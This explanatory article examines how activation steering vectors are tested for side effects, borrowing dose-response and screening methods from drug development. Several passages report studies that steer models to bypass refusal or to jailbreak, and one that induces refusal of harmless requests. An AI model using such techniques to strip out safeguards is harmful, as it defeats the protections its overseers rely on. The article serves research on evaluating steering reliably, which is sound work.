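# Testing steering vectors for side effects and for interactions with each other

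## Steering vectors and the drug tests they are compared with

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. An engineer finds a direction in the model's internal activations associated with a behaviour, such as refusing requests or flattering the user, and adds this direction, called a steering vector, to the activations as the model writes. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) needed less than five minutes on a single graphics processor to make one.

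A steering vector rarely changes only the behaviour its makers intended. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that steering a model towards concise answers can also make it seem less expert. A change in a behaviour other than the steered one is called an off-target effect, or side effect. Two vectors applied together can also weaken each other or break the output. Drug developers have long faced similar problems and routinely test for them, so their methods are an obvious starting point for testing steering vectors.

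### From activations to a steering vector

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to predict the next token. In Llama 2 7B, the smaller of the two models that Panickssery and colleagues steered, each list has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers.

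*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early recipe, which uses a single pair of prompts. One prompt expresses a property, such as love, and the other its opposite, such as hate. The difference between their activations at a chosen layer is the steering vector. A single pair also differs in many ways that have nothing to do with love, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each of their pairs repeats one multiple-choice question and varies only the answer letter at the end: one letter matches the behaviour, the other its opposite. They recorded the activations at that letter, h⁺ and h⁻, and took the mean difference over all N pairs:

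v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Steering then replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. In one of their examples a user proposes eating dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector at α = 2 the model called this a great idea, and at α = −2 it advised against it. The recipe has lasted: *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses the same two equations.

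Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of 4,096, and two contrast pairs gave the differences (2, 5, 1) and (4, 3, −1). Their mean is v = (3, 4, 0). If the activation in a new conversation is h = (2, 1, 2), steering at α = 0.5 changes it to (3.5, 3, 2), and steering at α = −0.5 changes it to (0.5, −1, 2).

Some researchers first scale v to length 1 and then rescale it to suit the layer. Ong and colleagues do this, so their α measures something different from the α of Panickssery and colleagues, and the two values are not comparable.

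Adding a vector is the commonest intervention, but there are others:

- **Removing a direction** subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it. In the toy case this turns (2, 1, 2) into (0.8, −0.6, 2), which has no component left along v.
- **Adding a sparse-autoencoder feature** uses the same addition, but the direction comes from a second, smaller network trained to break activations into many interpretable parts. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is a study of this kind.
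- **Rotating the activation** turns it towards the direction and leaves its length alone.

### Why side effects are to be expected

In the toy case, suppose the first of the three numbers also tracks how formal the answer will be. Although nobody built v to change formality, steering at α = 0.5 raises that number from 2 to 3.5, because v's first component is 3. Only a vector at right angles to the formality direction would leave the number unchanged.

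Features in a real model have to overlap because there are too many of them to all sit at right angles. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, while the autoencoder that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet yielded millions of features. Most of the overlaps can be very small, since a space of this size holds a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. But a large push along one direction can still shift features that overlap with it only slightly. Side effects can also come from the contrast pairs. If the examples of a behaviour tend to be longer or more polite than their opposites, the mean difference also contains length and politeness.

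Overlap between vectors is only part of the explanation. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tests this directly by taking the vector for one behaviour, subtracting its projection onto the direction of a second behaviour, and steering with what remains. The resulting vector still produced both behaviours, the second at rates of up to 80 per cent. Ong and colleagues found that similarity between vectors accounts for at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects.

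Much of the rest presumably arises in the layers after the injection point, which do not respond in proportion to what they receive. The first nonlinear step is normalisation, which each layer applies to the residual stream before using it. This discards the activation's length and keeps its direction. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) concludes that, for interventions on single neurons, adding a vector therefore in effect rotates the state. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and g times as long, the cosine of the angle between the new state and the vector is g/√(1 + g²). Raising g from 0.5 to 1 increases this cosine from 0.45 to 0.71. Raising g from 2 to 4 increases it only from 0.89 to 0.97, and by then little of the original activation is left for later layers to use. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) cites a theoretical result consistent with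 this, that at very large strengths the model's raw output scores approach a limit that no longer depends on the prompt.

Some behaviours may also not have a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats steering failures as a sign that the model entangles the concept with others, represents it differently in different contexts, or does not represent it linearly at all. A vector fitted to such a concept is an approximation, and its errors may affect other behaviours.

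### Scoring behaviour with a language-model judge

Finding a side effect requires scoring the model's behaviour. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, because the experimenter can read off the probability that the model assigns to each answer. Free text has to be read before it can be scored, and there is too much for people to read most of it. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 texts for each model and scored every text on 67 behaviours, or more than eight million scores per model.

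A second language model, called the judge, usually reads the text and scores it against a written rubric. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for the behaviour they were steering. Ong and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 4 and took the judge's expected score. For example, if the judge puts 70 per cent probability on a 3 and 30 per cent on a 4, the text gets 3.3. This method picks up shifts too small to change the judge's most probable score. To check the judge, Ong and colleagues had a model from another family rescore a subset, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93.

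That figure is good evidence that the results do not depend on the quirks of one judge. It is weaker evidence that the scores measure the qualities named in the rubric, because two judges can share a bias. A preference for longer answers is an obvious candidate, since they tend to look more thorough regardless of content. Ong and colleagues found that response length accounts for at most 19 per cent of the cross-effects they measured. An audit of the "length-controlled" metric in Pinto's study showed that it still correlated with length, and Pinto published the correction.

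Calls for this kind of measurement are fairly recent. In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) complained that many steering papers either did not measure the damage to a model's performance or measured it in ways that understated it. They called on researchers to evaluate side effects, and suggested running small versions of popular benchmarks and checking how well the steered model still predicts high-quality text. These checks would detect a broken model but miss a fluent, capable one that had become less honest. Goyal and Daumé, of the University of Maryland, have since written that researchers have widely studied how well steering works, but that tests of whether it changes only the intended property remain limited.

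### What drug developers test

The European Medicines Agency's *Safety Pharmacology Studies for Human Pharmaceuticals* (2001) distinguishes three kinds of drug study. Primary studies examine a substance's effects on its desired therapeutic target, and secondary studies examine its other effects. Safety pharmacology studies look for harm to bodily functions such as breathing and heartbeat at therapeutic doses and above.

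In secondary pharmacology, a company tests a candidate drug, mostly in laboratory dishes, against a panel of proteins that the drug should leave alone: receptors, ion channels, enzymes and transporters. According to *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure*, the aim is to lower the risk of toxicity by carrying forward the more specific molecules. *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes* describes the screen as coming before animal toxicology studies and typically covering about 70 to 200 targets. Brennan, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 18 companies for *The state of the art in secondary pharmacology* and call the practice standard, though the panels vary substantially between companies.

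The case for panel screening rests on a figure cited in *A proteomic platform to identify off-target proteins associated with therapeutic modalities*, that roughly 75 per cent of adverse drug reactions relate to a compound's pharmacological profile. That profile includes effects on the intended target as well as on others. Screening seems to have helped. *The Missing Enzymes* reports that recently marketed small-molecule drugs have significantly fewer off-target interactions than those approved more than a decade ago. However, a hit on the panel does not reliably predict what will happen to patients. In *A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations*, Sutherland, Yonchev and colleagues (2023) ran 1,958 drugs through 200 assays and found that 64 per cent of the links between targets and adverse reactions proposed in leading reviews were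 not statistically significant in their data.

Developers also measure a drug's effects over a range of doses, partly for historical reasons. *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, says that companies often launched drugs at doses well past the point where more drug brought more benefit. For example, excessive doses of thiazide diuretics, used for high blood pressure, caused potassium loss and other metabolic disturbances. The guidance treats every dose as having both wanted and unwanted effects, so developers need a dose-response curve for each. The European Medicines Agency adds that safety studies should test doses above the therapeutic range.

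Patients often take several drugs at once. The FDA's *M12 Drug Interaction Studies* (2024) gives this as the reason to study combinations, which can raise the risk of harm or change how well a treatment works. M12 covers only pharmacokinetic interactions, in which one drug alters how the body absorbs, breaks down or moves another. Cancer researchers have studied joint effects more extensively. The NCI-ALMANAC database, which *CLC-Pred Synergy* draws on, contains results from tests of 104 cancer drugs, singly and in more than 5,000 pairs, on 60 tumour cell lines.

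### How the two match, and where they part

| Drug testing | Activation steering |
|---|---|
| Compound | Steering vector |
| Dose | Steering strength α |
| Therapeutic target | Steered behaviour |
| Unintended targets | All other measured behaviours |
| Screening panel | Fixed panel of behaviours and abilities |
| Dose-response curve | Behaviour score plotted against strength |
| Therapeutic window | Usable range of strengths |
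| Inactive control | Matched control, such as a random direction of the same size |
| Patient | Prompt |
| Two drugs together | Two vectors together, set against a null model (a rule for what they would do if they did not interact) |

An average over prompts can hide differences between them, just as an average over patients can. According to the FDA's 1994 guidance, the average dose-response curve for a population is usually not the curve of any individual patient. Braun and colleagues report that the effect of steering also varies widely from one input to another, and that for some concepts the vector produces the opposite of the intended effect.

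The comparison is weakest in the row on unintended targets. Drugs act on proteins, which biologists can name and count even if no company screens them all, but there is no known list of targets for a steering vector. The 67 behaviours in the taxonomy of Ong and colleagues are categories that people thought worth naming, and another team would draw up a different list. A clean result therefore covers only the behaviours on the panel. A binding assay also detects only contact with a protein, from which someone must still infer harm, whereas a steering test scores the behaviour itself, which makes it closer to safety pharmacology than to a binding screen.

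Measurements of steering are less standardized than measurements of drugs. A binding constant is a physical quantity that a second laboratory can measure again, whereas a behaviour score is a judge's rating of a text against a rubric and can change with the judge or the rubric. Steering strength also has no common unit. In Pinto's experiments, the top of the scale was 4,096 for Gemma-3-12B and between 13 and 77 for the other models, while a milligram is the same amount in every patient. Unlike a dose, α can also be negative.

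Steering tests have a large advantage over drug tests because an experimenter can reset the model and run it again. According to the FDA guidance, when a drug's effect is delayed, lasting or irreversible, researchers usually have to give different doses to separate groups of patients. An experimenter can run the same prompt through a language model at every steering strength, including zero, so each prompt serves as its own control. Ong and colleagues ran each prompt at five strengths with four samples apiece. The reset is complete only between conversations, because text the model wrote under steering stays in the context and can influence later replies after the vector is removed.

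Interactions between steering vectors are only partly comparable to drug interactions. Nothing metabolises a steering vector, so most of the FDA's interaction guidance has no counterpart. The closer parallel is the pharmacodynamic interaction, in which two drugs act on the same body, but the guidance doesn't cover this type. Normalisation does create something like a pharmacokinetic interaction. If a steering vector is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, adding it produces an activation whose alignment with the vector is 0.71. Adding a second vector of the same length, perpendicular to both, lowers the alignment with the first vector to 0.58, even though the first vector's α is unchanged.

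### Pharmacological terms in steering research

Several steering papers already use terms from drug testing. Anthropic used the terms "on-target" and "off-target effects" in 2024, after finding that a feature for gender-bias awareness also changed age-bias scores. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) sorts vectors by dose-response pattern and finds a "therapeutic window" for some of them. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) marks three points on its dose-response curves: where behaviour flips, where steering works best and where the output collapses. Liu compares an intervention to a compound that is inert at a low dose and toxic at an overdose. Pinto uses the most technical terms: potency, efficacy and the EC50, the strength that produces half the maximum effect.

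These papers mostly use one part of the procedure at a time. Pinto compares whole curves with those of matched random directions, but only for a narrow set of behaviours. Ong and colleagues use a broad panel, a range of strengths and random controls, but steer one behaviour at a time. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) combines vectors for output language, jailbreaking and conciseness, and finds that combinations grow less reliable as the vectors become more alike. Putting a single vector through the whole sequence, from the choice of strength to tests in combination, is still only a proposal. Steering experiments have to justify each step, because a method's success with proteins and patients is no evidence that it works on directions in a residual stream.

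## Choosing the steering strength

The first step in testing a steering vector is to choose its strength, because every later measurement depends on it. Suppose a tester applies a vector at α = 1, finds no loss in mathematics performance and calls it safe for mathematics. If the vector only has its intended effect from α = 2, and mathematics performance starts to drop at α = 1.5, the finding is correct but useless. A single test at α = 4 could make the vector seem more harmful than it is, since a push that large may break the model whatever its direction.

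The tester also cannot work out the effects at other strengths from the effects at one. *Characterizing heterogeneous single-cell dose responses computationally and experimentally* reports that when individual breast cancer cells were treated with drugs, their response at a very low or very high dose had little or no correlation with the dose that produced half the effect. A tester therefore needs whole dose-response curves for both wanted and unwanted effects, as a drug developer does.

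### The four-parameter curve

Pharmacologists usually summarise such a curve with four numbers:

E(d) = E0 + (Emax − E0) / (1 + (EC50/d)^n)

Here d is the strength and E(d) is the behaviour's score at that strength. E0 is the score without steering, and Emax is the level at which the curve flattens out. EC50, the half-effect strength, is the strength at which the score is halfway between E0 and Emax. The exponent n sets the steepness. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the full effect takes an 81-fold increase in strength if n = 1, but only a threefold increase if n = 4. The formula requires a positive d, so steering away from a behaviour (a negative α) needs a separate curve.

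*An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* traces the underlying model to Hill, who devised it in 1910 to describe how haemoglobin takes up oxygen. The same form can describe harmful effects as well as beneficial ones, and *On-target inhibition of Cryptosporidium parvum by nitazoxanide (NTZ) and paclitaxel (PTX)* uses it for both a drug's effect on a parasite and its toxicity to the host cells.

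EC50 measures potency, meaning how little of the vector it takes to get an effect, while Emax measures how large the effect can become. A more potent vector can have a smaller maximum effect. For example, suppose vector A raises a score from 10 to at most 30 with an EC50 of 0.1, and vector B raises it from 10 to at most 80 with an EC50 of 0.3 (n = 2 for both). At a strength of 0.1, A scores 20 and B scores 17. At 0.3, A scores 28 and B scores 45. Comparing them only at 0.1 would favor A, even though B can raise the score much further. *Quantification of sensitivity and resistance of breast cancer cell lines* reports the same pattern in cancer drugs, where those aimed at tubulin and the proteasome were among the most potent, but HDAC inhibitors and DNA cross-linkers had the largest maximum effect.

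A curve that flattens early also makes "half" ambiguous. *Integrating heterogeneous drug sensitivity data from cancer pharmacogenomic studies* calls the dose that gives half of a drug's own maximum effect the EC50, and the dose that halves growth the IC50. The two differ for the cancer drug selumetinib, which slows cell growth without stopping it completely. Vector A's score is 20 at its EC50, and no strength will raise it to 50. A tester should therefore always report Emax with EC50.

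*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives some theoretical reason to expect the probability of a steered concept to follow an S-shaped curve as α rises. It analyses a simplified model in which each concept is a fixed set of words. In this model, most individual words become more likely, peak and then fade, while only a few keep rising until they crowd out the rest. Words outside the steered concept peak earlier than words inside it, which suggests that at intermediate values of α the concept is strong and the vocabulary is still varied. In experiments on eleven real models, the concept curves were mostly S-shaped. In some of the exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

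The same analysis covers the model's average loss in predicting text. At small strengths, the increase in loss is proportional to α², so doubling α quadruples it. A well-trained model is at a minimum of this loss, so a small step in any direction raises it only slightly. At very large strengths, where the output no longer depends on the prompt, the loss levels off.

If a small steering strength α barely raises the average loss, that is reassuring about the model's general competence, but it is only weak evidence that there are no side effects. Training brings the average loss near a minimum, but it does not do the same for particular behaviours such as honesty or politeness, so these can shift in direct proportion to α while the loss barely changes.

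### A common unit for strength

Since raw values of α have no common unit, a better measure is the relative strength, which divides the length of the added vector by the average length r of the unsteered activations at that layer:

η = ‖αv‖ / r

The toy vector v = (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so α = 0.5 adds a vector of length 2.5. If the activations at that layer have an average length of 10, η is 0.25. At a layer where they average 50, the same α gives an η of 0.05. For this reason, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports η next to every α, and fixes η at 0.20 when comparing steering at different depths.

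The relative strength depends on exactly what a paper divides by. Yap's *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* gives one setting as 12.8 times the "RMS norm" of the residual stream. If this is the root mean square of the 2,048 individual numbers in an activation, the relative strength is 12.8/√2048, or about 0.28. If it is the typical length of the whole activation, the relative strength is 12.8, and almost nothing of the original activation would remain. The first reading is much more likely, because the model stayed coherent in 74 per cent of tasks at that setting.

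Relative strength removes most, but not all, of the differences in scale between models. Pinto found that half-effect strengths in chat varied 479-fold across six combinations of model and behaviour. Dividing by activation length cut this to about 22-fold, still above the tenfold limit Pinto had set beforehand. Models also differ in the relative strength at which their output collapses. Liu steered single neurons, with the dose defined as the same ratio as η, and found that output collapsed at about 1.4 to 1.7 in the Qwen and Llama families but at 0.31 in Gemma, so a dose of 0.5 that is moderate for a Llama neuron would be destructive for a Gemma one.

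### Finding the usable range

The usable range runs from the lowest strength that produces enough of the intended effect to the highest strength whose losses are tolerable. Before seeing the results, the tester should decide how much effect is enough and how much loss is tolerable.

In an invented example, steering raises the score for a behaviour by up to 60 points, with an EC50 of 0.10 and n = 2. It also lowers accuracy on a general knowledge test by up to 40 points, with an EC50 of 0.40 and n = 3. The strengths are relative.

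| Strength | Gain in the steered behaviour (points) | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 0.17 | 45 | 2.9 |
| 0.20 | 48 | 4.4 |
| 0.40 | 56 | 20 |

Suppose the tester wants a gain of at least 30 points and will accept a loss of at most 3. The gain reaches 30 at a strength of 0.10. The loss reaches 3 when 40/(1 + (0.40/d)³) = 3, which gives d = 0.173. The usable range is therefore 0.10 to 0.173, and the gain at 0.173 is 45 points. Raising the strength from 0.20 to 0.40 would add 8 points to the gain and about 16 to the loss. If the panel contains several side effects, each has its own upper limit, and the lowest of these limits is the top of the usable range.

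Drug developers express the width of this range as a ratio called the therapeutic index, which has more than one definition. *Controlled Drug Delivery Systems* divides the dose that is toxic in half of the subjects by the dose that is effective in half of them. The nearest equivalent here is the ratio of the two EC50s, which is 4. *Precision Dosing Priority Criteria* divides the highest tolerated dose by the lowest effective one, which gives only 1.7 here. According to that paper, a drug with an index above 10 is easy to dose in most patients, while cut-offs for a narrow index are 2 or 3. The ratio of EC50s overstates the usable range in this example because it places "harm" at a loss of 20 points, and the tester would have stopped raising the strength long before that. For steering, the ratio of the highest tolerated strength to the lowest effective one is less misleading.

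Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend a similar procedure. The tester discards every strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then picks from the rest the one whose output shows the most of the intended concept while keeping the loss of quality within a limit.

Comparing two steering methods fairly also requires matching them on how much they disrupt the model, because the same coefficient can have very different effects. In a sweep on Qwen3.6-27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), uniform steering moved the activations far more than two gentler methods did across the range of coefficients. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) deals with this by comparing methods at equal coherence. For each method, a search starts with α between 0 and 10, then repeatedly tries the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the target coherence.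 It stops when the interval is narrower than 0.01 or it has used up its steps, and then interpolates the trait score at the target. The search takes little compute, but it works only if coherence falls steadily as α rises.

### Curves with other shapes

Behaviour doesn't always change steadily as steering strength increases. Yap steered five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B while the model worked on 50 tasks using tools such as web search and code execution. Yap tested most of the vectors at strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and the autonomy vector also at 5 and 10.

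As Yap increased the strength of the autonomy vector, the number of tool calls the model made on its own initiative rose and then fell. Without steering, the model made 0.30 such calls per task and asked the user for help 1.04 times. At α = 2 it made 2.10 calls and asked 0.12 times. At α = 3 it made 1.92 calls, and at α = 5 it made none in any task. The calls stopped somewhere between 3 and 5, a range Yap did not test. The deference vector followed the same pattern but failed at a lower strength. When Yap added it at every token, the model stopped calling tools entirely at α = 3.

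Each increase in the strength of the vector for eagerness to use tools raised the average number of calls the model made on its own initiative, from 0.30 to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00. The share of tasks with no tool calls changed less steadily. It was 38 per cent without steering, 58 per cent at α = 2 and 26 per cent at α = 3, so a tester who stopped at α = 2 might have concluded from this share that the vector made the model less eager to use tools. At α = 3 the model made more than four tool calls per task, 88 per cent of them web searches. Yap describes the change between α = 2 and α = 3 as a phase transition, but the jump appears only in the share of tasks with no calls, and three strengths are too few to say much about how sudden it was.

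Yap found that the vectors for persistence and risk-taking only suppressed behavior. As α rose, the model asked the user for help less often but did nothing else instead. Tuning the strength of such a vector will not give it a usable range.

The four-parameter curve cannot fully describe any of these patterns. At best it fits the rising side of an inverted U, so a tester has to find the collapse first and leave out the strengths beyond it.

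Liu gives a rule for when steering a single neuron has a usable range of strengths. As the activation rotates towards the neuron's direction, the behaviour flips at one angle, the trigger, and the output breaks down at another, the ceiling. Coherent control is possible only if the trigger comes first. For refusal, the trigger was typically at a cosine of about 0.45, which corresponds to a relative strength of 0.50. Some Llama and Qwen neurons have a ceiling of 1.4, nearly three times that strength, which leaves a usable range. With Gemma's ceiling of 0.31, the output would break down before refusal changed.

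As Liu acknowledges, the rule is close to a definition unless someone can predict the trigger and the ceiling in advance. Liu tried this on 15 neurons that were not used to develop the rule. Liu correctly predicted whether control was possible for 11 of them, but always guessing the more common answer would have been right for 10. The window is a useful way to think about a failed vector, but it cannot yet replace testing a range of strengths.

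### The same vector in chat and in an agent

Most researchers calibrate steering vectors on single questions in a chat, but developers may then use the same model as an agent, which works through a task over several turns, calls tools and reads their output. Pinto tested whether a strength chosen in chat has the same effect in an agent by trying a range of strengths on six models in both settings. The vectors either induced refusal or bypassed it, and each combination of model and behaviour was tested on about 200 prompts. Pinto fitted a four-parameter curve in each setting, but only where at least five strengths covered a fourfold range around the midpoint.

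Six combinations passed Pinto's checks:

| Model and aim of steering | EC50 in chat | EC50 as agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |

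The half-effect strength fell in three models and rose in Llama. In Qwen2.5-3B the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Using Qwen2.5-7B's half-effect strength for bypassing refusal in chat would give the agent almost three times its own half-effect strength.

Earlier work had summarised such changes with a single ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at the same strength. Pinto shows that this ratio depends heavily on the strength. For inducing refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, it went from 10.05 at one end of the range to 0.84 at the other, so the same vector had about ten times as much effect in the agent as in chat at one strength, and less effect than in chat at another. In Llama, the ratio went from 0.07 to 1.11. All five combinations that Pinto scored this way had ratios above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others.

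If the agent's curve lies to the left of the chat curve, the ratio is very large at weak doses, because they affect the agent but do almost nothing in chat. At strong doses both curves are near their maximum and the ratio approaches 1. It can fall below 1 only if the curves cross, which requires them to differ by more than a shift. Pinto found such a difference in three of the five combinations.

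The claim that half-effect strengths move in *opposite* directions is less certain, because only Llama shifted upward. Its shift was +1.01, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.27. When Pinto applied a stricter rule that drops strengths near the collapse, the estimate became +1.35 and the interval just included zero. But the study's admission rules made upward shifts harder to detect than downward ones, so finding only one doesn't show that they are rare.

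Pinto excluded what would have been the largest upward shift in half-effect strength because it was an artefact of curve fitting. When OLMo-2-7B worked as an agent, the vector for inducing refusal had nearly its full effect at a strength of 30 and none at 43, where only 1 per cent of the output was coherent. The fitted curve inverted to fit this drop and put the midpoint at 37.1, which implied that the half-effect strength had risen by 20.4. The point where the measured effect actually crossed the halfway mark implied a decrease of 3.6. Without the coherence data, the artefact would have looked like the strongest result in the study.

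There is no known shortcut for predicting the shift. In all five combinations Pinto examined, activations were 9 to 14 per cent shorter in the agent than in chat. A fixed α is therefore relatively stronger in the agent, which would explain a lower half-effect strength but not Llama's higher one. Pinto also built a predictor that fitted the earlier models well, but it forecast an upward shift for Gemma, whose half-effect strength fell by 38 per cent.

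Even among chat prompts, a strength calibrated on one set can be wrong for another. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) steered the model Tülu-3-8B to refuse harmless requests and recorded the lowest whole-number strength that worked on each one. For the same vector, the median was 1 on the OR-Bench prompts, 3 on XSTest and 5 on Alpaca. OR-Bench and XSTest contain requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, so the model presumably starts closer to refusing them. Bodin and colleagues count a vector as successful on a prompt if any strength works. This is a fair way to compare directions, but it overstates how well one fixed setting would work for a user.

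A vector therefore needs a new sweep for a new model, a different kind of request, or a move from chat to agent use.

### Choosing a setting and then checking it

A sweep creates a problem of its own. If a tester tries many strengths and keeps the best one, luck will have helped to pick it, and its measured losses will be too low on average. Raj dealt with this by choosing each setting on one set of questions and checking it on another. The study covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj steered each behaviour both up and down, which made 56 cases. The procedure had five steps:

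1. **Split the data.** Each behaviour had separate examples for building the vector, choosing the setting and the final check. For sycophancy these numbered 900, 300 and 300.
2. **Choose the layer.** Raj scanned every layer at α = −1 and α = 1, then tried nine values of α from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around the best one. The layer with the largest combined effect in both directions won, regardless of its side effects.
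3. **Measure the losses.** At that layer, Raj ran every strength on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense). A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the budget on all three. The budgets were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points.
4. **Freeze the setting.** Raj kept the acceptable strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if no strength was both acceptable and useful.
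5. **Check it on new questions.** A setting survived if the lower end of the interval for its effect was above zero and all three tests were again within budget. Raj did not allow a second choice after a failure.

| Loss budget | Cases with a nonzero setting | Kept the behavioural effect | Stayed within budget | Survived both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
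| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | not stated | not stated | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages leave out cases where Raj's procedure resulted in no steering. As a share of all 56 cases, survival was 16 per cent at a budget of 1 point, 71 per cent at 3 points and 77 per cent at 5. Relaxing the budget from 1 point to 3 makes steering possible in most cases, and relaxing it to 5 adds little more.

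The intended effects held up on new questions. Steering shifted the average probability of the chosen answer by 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and by 12.4 on the new ones, while matched random or scrambled directions did almost nothing. At the tightest budget, however, losses exceeded the limit in 15 of the 24 cases.

Steering did not necessarily do real damage in all 15. Suppose steering changes 5 per cent of a model's answers on a 1,500-question test, with as many corrections as new errors. Accuracy is unchanged, but the 95 per cent interval for the change still extends to a loss of about 1.1 points, which exceeds a 1-point limit. Some settings must also have passed the selection stage by luck, which would not carry over to the next test. Raj notes that the low survival rate may partly reflect these cautious intervals. A tester who wants to enforce a 1-point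 limit needs considerably more questions.

At the 3-point threshold, 12 of Qwen's 14 settings passed, but only 8 of Mistral's did. MMLU often limited the steering strength for Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag often limited it for the other three models. Using only one of these tests would have let through some settings that the other would have rejected.

Raj then tested the settings chosen at 3 points on tasks not used to select them. Results on free text were mixed. A judge model rated answers to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4. Sycophancy changed as intended, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, and hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered it up or down. A strength that works on multiple-choice questions may therefore need recalibrating,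 or may not work at all, when the model writes its own answers.

Performance also fell outside the three protected tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. The intervals supported a decrease in only 14 of the 56 individual results and overlapped zero in the other 42. But Raj used just 64 problems, so each was worth 1.6 points. If steering changed a fifth of the answers, the interval would extend about 11 points either way, and a loss of 10 points could easily go undetected. The 42 results are therefore mostly inconclusive. The average is stronger evidence of a real loss, but weaker than 56 independent tests would provide, because all 56 results came from the same problems.

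The evidence from ordinary text is firmer because it covers 32,768 tokens per model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose by an average of 6.63 per cent on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The increase in prediction loss correlated strongly with relative strength (rank correlation 0.82). When two strengths fit the budget and have nearly the same effect on the behaviour, the weaker one is better because it will probably do less damage to untested abilities.

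## Choosing which behaviours to test

Raj's settings preserved performance on three multiple-choice tests but not on school mathematics, so the choice of which behaviours to test matters as much as the choice of steering strength. Drug developers face a similar choice because they can't test a compound on every protein in the body. Steering researchers can learn from how drug developers choose and from what they leave out.

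### How drug companies built their panels

The best-known panel for screening drugs for adverse effects has 44 targets. *Reducing safety-related drug attrition* (Bowes, Brown and colleagues, 2012) proposed these targets, which have a recognised link to such effects, and described how AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Pfizer screened their compounds. The targets are 24 membrane receptors, eight ion channels, six enzymes, three transporters, two hormone receptors and one kinase (an enzyme that modifies other molecules). According to *Challenging the status quo*, 30 of the 44 are relevant to the heart and circulation.

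Roche started instead from a database of compounds with results from 123 assays (Bendels, Bissantz and colleagues, 2019, *Safety screening in early drug discovery*). A compound counted as a hit if it reached half of its inhibiting effect at a concentration of 1 micromolar or less. When the same compounds hit several targets, Roche kept the target with the highest hit rate and dropped the others as redundant. The 47 top-ranked assays picked up 95 per cent of the compounds. Roche then added three targets with established safety concerns, for a total of 50. The method relies on new compounds behaving like old ones, because a new kind of compound could hit a dropped target without hitting the one kept in its place.

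Other companies have made different choices. Brennan and colleagues found safety-related targets that most of the panels used at their 18 companies did not cover. *The Missing Enzymes* examined 85 published drug studies, whose screens ranged from 30 targets to more than 250. Even short published lists overlap only partly. A panel from the drug company AbbVie has six enzymes, as does the panel from Bowes and colleagues, but only four are on both.

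*Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure* reports growing overlap between companies' screening strategies. Some of this overlap may reflect which panels contractors sell. One contractor, Eurofins, ran nearly 70 per cent of the screens in the 85 studies, and its standard panel has the same 44 targets as that of Bowes and colleagues. Any target missing from that panel is therefore also missing from the screens of companies that buy it. Enzymes make up 31 per cent of the targets of approved small-molecule drugs but only 11 per cent of the targets in the screens, and 22 per cent of the studies tested no enzymes.

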